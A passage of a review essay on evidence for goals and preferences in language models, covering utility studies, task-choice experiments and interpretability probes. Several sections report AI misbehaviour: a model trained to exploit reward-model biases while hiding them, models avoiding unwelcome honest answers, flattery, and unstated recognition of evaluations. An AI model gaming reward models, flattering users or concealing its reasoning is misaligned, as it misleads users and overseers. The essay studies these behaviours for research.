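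The trade-offs between outcomes changed even more. Trhlik and colleagues calculated the exchange rate between two outcomes as the ratio of their utilities, with "no change" set to zero. For the median pair, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. These ratios can vary greatly when one of the utilities is close to zero, so a comparison with large sums of money is more informative. The rate between money and human life still varied by a factor of 1.89. A figure like ten American lives for one Japanese life may therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

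Ordinary sensitivity to wording doesn't seem to explain this. In a related experiment, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries on qualities such as culture and beauty. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's values change or only its guess about what readers expect. A model writing a school essay, for example, may pick the option that is easier to defend in an essay. But the same doubt applies to the bare question that Mazeika and colleagues used. Models answered it in a distinct style, formal and heavily hedged, and their rankings there were among the most unusual of the five. It is hard to see why those answers should count as the model's real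 values and the others as a performance.

### Making an outcome slightly better

A model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer an improved version of the first. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 of the original outcomes, using Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each. The model being tested chose between each of the seven versions, including the original, and the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. For each statement, the share of trials in which the model chose the outcome should never fall as the outcome improves. Shares of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass this test, but if the fifth were 45%, the whole series would fail.

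On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of series passed. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They could tell which version was better, but their choices didn't consistently reflect this when they compared the versions with something else.

The results are also evidence against the claim that coherence rises with scale. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. Reasoning helped more than size did, raising the smallest version, Nano, from 25.3% to 58.2%, above the full-size model without reasoning.

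This test is very strict. One small dip fails a series, and people would probably produce some dips too. How good a version was still helped to predict held-out choices, so the models' preferences usually moved in the right direction. The lowest score, 10.1%, is probably misleading, because the researchers read that model's preferences from exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts. High scores can also mislead, since a series that never changes passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices changed little as the outcomes improved.

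Mazeika and colleagues probably found so few cycles because most of their outcomes were far apart in value. A utility function that predicts those choices well can still get many close comparisons wrong, so it may be a poor guide to how a model trades off similar outcomes.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

None of these studies gave a model a choice that was certain to have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models such a choice by having them pick between two tasks and then start the one they picked.

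In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same amount of writing, most models were more likely to choose the short version of a tedious task than of a creative one, and this difference was larger in more capable models. A general preference for short answers wouldn't explain the difference. But models might avoid long lists because they expect to make mistakes in them, rather than because they dislike tedium.

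In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but some were artificial, designed to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can write anything. Nearly every model liked these "leisure" questions best. Style may partly explain this, because a language model wrote these questions and the models also preferred well-written ones. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means they would choose an otherwise similar question instead about 86% of the time.

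More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (correlation −0.67). Some of the weaker models often picked an option because of its position, which creates cycles. Excluding those models weakened the correlation to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. In a third set of choices, between professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 with such models excluded.

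These results are the best evidence that models act on preferences of their own, because each choice determined what the model did next. Wang and colleagues also argue that training doesn't obviously explain many of the preferences, since users want help with tedious work. But the preferences are about which task to do, so they aren't evidence of whether a model would act to save Japanese lives or prevent changes to its values. The models also had to choose one of the two tasks, and a model that consistently picks metaphors over alphabetising when asked may do nothing to get more metaphors to write.

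### A better test of the utility view

The best reply on behalf of the utility view is that effort is the wrong thing to measure, because developers train models to do every task well, whoever benefits. A good surgeon doesn't operate more carefully when the hospital promises to donate to her favourite charity, but her preference still affects where she donates her own money. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues that fits this reply. It found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

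Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. If people let models advise on aid budgets, preferences like these could do harm even if they don't make any model try harder.

This reply shows that a model's stated preferences can affect decisions that people hand to it. It doesn't show that a model would pursue its preferred outcome without being asked to choose, which is what people usually fear when they hear that an AI has its own goals.

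A better test would give an agent an ordinary task with two equally good solutions that differ only in a side effect, such as which of two charities receives the leftover money. The researchers would fit the agent's utilities beforehand in separate conversations, check that it believed the side effects were real, and avoid mentioning preferences during the task. They would then swap the side effects between the two solutions. If the agent switched solutions to keep the outcome it had ranked higher, and did so in many contexts, its fitted utilities would predict its actions and not just its answers. The evidence would be even stronger if the agent accepted a slightly worse result on its task to get that outcome.

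## Looking for goals in language model activations

Since a language model's answers are a poor guide to what it will pursue, researchers have also looked for goals in its activations. They first need to know what a goal would look like in that form. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes looking for what philosophers call propositional attitudes. These combine an attitude, such as belief or desire, with a proposition, such as "it is raining". Someone can believe that it is raining, want it to rain or just suppose that it is, and will behave differently in each case.

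Identifying a network's goals takes more than finding which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the whole proposition is known, the system's attitude toward it may not be. A system that represents a war starting may believe that one has started or may be trying to start one. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that records both the propositions and the system's attitudes toward them. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, an 80% probability of winning if it moves its queen to f8, and the resulting goal of making that move. Chalmers uses "goal" in a sense that applies even to a thermostat, so a system wouldn't need a mind to have such a log.

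According to Chalmers, most theories hold that what an internal state represents depends on the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. Use matters most for desires, because a desire is largely a tendency to act, but a probe detects only information. We can train a probe for "the cheese is on the left" with examples in which it is and examples in which it isn't, but to train one for "the model wants cheese", we would already need to know when the model wants cheese. Chalmers therefore thinks that probing doesn't obviously extend from beliefs to goals.

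A lasting goal might also not appear in the activations. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep, and Chalmers suggests that a network would store inactive attitudes like this in its weights. The Sokoban network, for example, encoded the importance of targets mostly in its weights.

In most experiments, researchers avoid these problems by giving the model a goal in the prompt. They then look for beliefs and plans that would explain its behaviour if it had that goal.

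### A maze, a map and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, which saw a whole grid as text and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. They first tested whether its success depended on the layout. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. But this test might have missed a habit of going right. If the original grids favoured no direction, such a habit would have helped on as many originals as mirror images.

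The researchers then added a key and a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. The model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

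Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games that keys are worth having. This would be a small example of a goal from training competing with the goal in the prompt. However, even when there was no door, the prompt explained how keys work and said that the model must pick up the key before it could open the door, so some of the detours may have come from the instructions. Replacing the key with an object that the prompt doesn't mention would help separate the two explanations.

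The researchers used probes to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations. The map was about 75% accurate just before the model reasoned about its move and 60% accurate just afterwards. They also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time using those from afterwards. For sequences of five moves or more, it did better with the earlier activations, which let it predict all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases.

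Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about the route. But this baseline is weak, because routes often continue in a straight line and a decoder could learn that. The change during reasoning suggests that the model goes from representing the maze in general to preparing its next move. It can still read the grid in its prompt, so it doesn't need to keep the map in the same activations.

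### Do wrong moves fit a false map?

Like the A* mouse with a wall missing from its map, the model may make wrong moves because of a false belief about the maze. Arghal and colleagues therefore calculated the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were right on that map. They conclude that many of its failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

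This conclusion is plausible, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would fit the decoded map by chance. Suppose the model is in a corridor with the goal to its left. The only wrong move along the corridor is to the right, and any map that puts the goal on the right will fit that move, whether or not the model represents the goal as being there.

Arghal and colleagues also report the opposite figure, the share of moves that were wrong on the decoded map but right in the real maze. Together, the two figures roughly indicate whether the model followed the decoded map or the real maze when they differed.

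| Grid size | Moves right only in the real maze | Moves right only on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| 15 by 15 | 13.1% | 12.8% |

The model followed the real maze much more often than the decoded map on small grids, and about equally often on large ones. A model that planned well would nearly always follow a map that exactly matched its beliefs, so the decoded map must leave out a lot of what the model knows. When the test allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fit more of the model's moves than the real maze did, but this more lenient test would raise any agent's score.

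Even a perfect fit would not identify the goal by itself, because the researchers assumed that goal when they calculated the best moves. The evidence would be better if they also tried other goals, such as reaching the key, and found that these fit the wrong moves less well.

A still better test would be to move the goal on the model's internal map and see whether the model heads for the new location. The patching experiments came closest to this, but all 456 attempts at a single layer failed. Overwriting every layer at once did work, but doing this where the model reads the grid's text is almost the same as giving it a different grid. The result shows that the model uses the grid it reads, which was already clear from the model's success, but not that it uses the map the probes decoded.

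### Good information and bad moves

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of failure, in which a model's activations contain the right answer but the model does something else. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 5-by-5 grids. The models could see only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt listed everything they had seen so far. The models reached the goal within 24 steps in 13% to 58% of runs, and often went back and forth between the same squares.

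The researchers defined the value of a move as minus the number of steps that would remain after it, treating unseen squares as open. They trained a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves from activations recorded before the model wrote anything. They then compared the move with the highest predicted value with the move the model chose.

| Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Neither right |
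|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The results were similar in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the models had to buy a product that matched a request. The researchers estimated the value of clicking on each product by letting the model continue from there 40 times and averaging the reward. The probe was right and the model wrong in about 40% to 44% of cases, while the reverse was true in 8% to 13%.

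Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation. It resembles the chess network that finds a winning move and plays another. Although the prompt contained all the information needed to compute the values, the probe probably did not do all of that computation itself, because it was linear and a related probe also predicted distances well where a wall forced a detour. But "value" here means closeness to the goal in the prompt, so the probe shows that the model has information about which move would achieve that goal, but not that the model values achieving it.

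The two studies explain GPT-OSS-20B's errors differently, perhaps partly because their probes differed in accuracy. On the small grids, Luo and colleagues decoded 96% of squares correctly, so false beliefs about the map could explain few of the model's errors. Arghal and colleagues decoded larger grids less accurately, so some of the model's apparent false beliefs may be probe errors. In those cases, the model may have had the right information but failed to use it.

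Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models use the values. Steering along the probe's own direction had little effect when they scaled the change to match the probe's readings, and inconsistent effects when they made it larger. They had more success with a method called Natural Value Transport, which learns how activations normally change when values change. In the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was blocked in one and open in the other. For each pair they recorded the change in the decoded values, Δv, and the change in the activations, Δh, and then found the matrix B that best satisfied

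Δh ≈ B Δv

To make a model favour a move, the researchers chose a Δv that raised that move's value relative to the alternative, and added B Δv to the model's activations.

Natural Value Transport can change a model's choice when steering along a probe's direction doesn't. Suppose that each extra unit of value raises one activation by 1 and another by 3, but the second is much noisier. A probe will rely mainly on the first. If the later layers use only the second, steering along the probe's direction will change the probe's output but not the model's choice. Natural Value Transport changes both activations in their usual proportions, including the one the later layers respond to.

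The researchers used the probe to choose the better move and the learned transformation to steer the model towards it. Success in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model, though the smaller gains could be due to chance because there were only 100 test grids. Rewards in WebShop also rose for all three models.

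These gains don't prove that the models started using values they hadn't used before. The transformation came from blocking and unblocking squares, so steering might partly have changed which squares the model represented as blocked. The "cheese vector" in the maze network had the same problem, since it seemed to affect whether the network detected the cheese. This objection applies less to the WebShop results, because the researchers compared two products on the same page.

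### Rhymes chosen in advance

The clearest example of a target inside a language model is a planned rhyme, which lasts for only one line of verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model wrote a second line about hunger that ended with "rabbit". To find out when it chose this word, they approximated part of the network with a more readable copy made of "features", units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

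When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to suit. The original line compared the hunger to a starving rabbit, while the new one called it "a powerful habit". The researchers also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, even when that word didn't rhyme. This resembles the goal-swap test for the A* mouse.

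Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some plans or the model doesn't always plan. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence also came from a few examples and one closed model. They tested 23 open models with a simpler method. They took the average difference in activations between first lines with two different endings, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added it to the activations at the end of a new first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B then ended its second line with "golden light" instead of "joy will sing".

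Steering could change a line's ending even if the model hadn't planned it. It may have changed which sound the model was trying to rhyme with, and the model could have waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. To rule this out, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Even without the first line, all the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have led up to the rhyme. After steering, they led up to the new rhyme about as well, although the effects were weaker in small models.

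Models also plan this way outside poetry. When Maar and colleagues steered models towards a different answer to a question, the models often changed "an" to "a" before they reached the new noun. However, a planned word guides only the sentence that contains it. The planned word would be more like a lasting goal if the model could recover it after an interruption. We could test this by inserting an awkward phrase halfway through a line and checking whether the model still reached "rabbit".

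### A model with a known hidden objective

Researchers can test methods for finding lasting goals on a model whose goal they already know. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained such a model to exploit the biases of reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model was first trained on documents about a fictional study that listed these biases. It was then trained to exploit some of them, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and penalized for mentioning them.

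The model also began to exploit biases on the list that nobody had trained it to exploit. One was that, according to the documents, reward models give higher scores to poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself, and the model started to add such verses. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just separate habits.

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature inside the model that represented the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text without the conversation format. Suppressing this feature and several related ones lowered the probability of an extra verse in one poem from about 48% to 12%. In an answer about law schools, the model had gone on to recommend calling the emergency number in 42% of samples and voting in 56%, both of which the biases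 favoured. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

The mechanism was different for chocolate, which the model had been trained to add to recipes. Features for recipes now promoted the word "chocolate" directly, with only a weak contribution from the bias features. This resembles how long training turned the rats' goal-directed action into a habit. But the general aim still had some effect. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "chocolate", and suppressing the bias features changed its answer to "vegetables".

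This is better evidence of a goal than a probe alone, because the features affected several behaviours in the expected direction. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Someone who found the same feature in an unfamiliar model might conclude only that the model contained information about the biases, since a model with the goal of avoiding them would need to represent them too. The feature would also be a poor warning sign, because it was active in every conversation, including harmless ones.

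A revaluation test like the one Højmark and colleagues used could show more. We could teach the model that reward models no longer give higher scores for extra verses, then see whether it stops writing them without further practice.

### Finding a goal that nobody defined

A common objection to probing is that researchers find only what they have defined. Arghal and colleagues used probes to look for walls and goal squares, and Luo and colleagues used them to look for distances, but the models may organise their information quite differently. To address the worry that such correlations are too easy to find, Chalmers suggests combining probes with interventions. For example, researchers have edited a network's representation of an Othello board and found that its moves then suited the edited board. This is a good way to test whether a network uses something we have found, but it doesn't help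 with a goal that nobody thought to look for.

Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a short list of features from a very large set. Chalmers discusses one with 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. But just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and many of those represented single concepts, such as sadness, rather than whole propositions. It can also be unclear what attitude a feature involves. One feature was active when Claude flattered the user, which might mean that Claude had the goal of flattering the user or just that it was doing so.

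The experiments also used simple tasks and models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Even with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An agent that works on a project for hours would be harder to study, because its plans may be partly in its notes and its goal may drift as its transcript grows.

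Tools that translate activations into ordinary language may be more useful for such agents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, and a description can include both a proposition and an attitude towards it, such as "the model wants to finish quickly".

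The descriptions can reveal thoughts that a model doesn't express. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that descriptions suggested Claude recognised 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark as part of an evaluation. But the post warns that descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined, so even a recurring theme needs independent confirmation. It also warns against rewarding models for descriptions that look harmless, because this could teach them to satisfy the reader.

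In its assessment of the 2026 security incidents, Anthropic treated descriptions of this kind as only weak evidence of what Mythos 5 believed. A description that attributes a goal to a model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. One way to test it would be to change "wants to finish quickly" to "wants to be thorough", use the second language model to convert the new description back into an activation, and insert that activation into the original model. If the model then checked its work more carefully across many different tasks, we would have evidence that the description had identified something that controls its behaviour.
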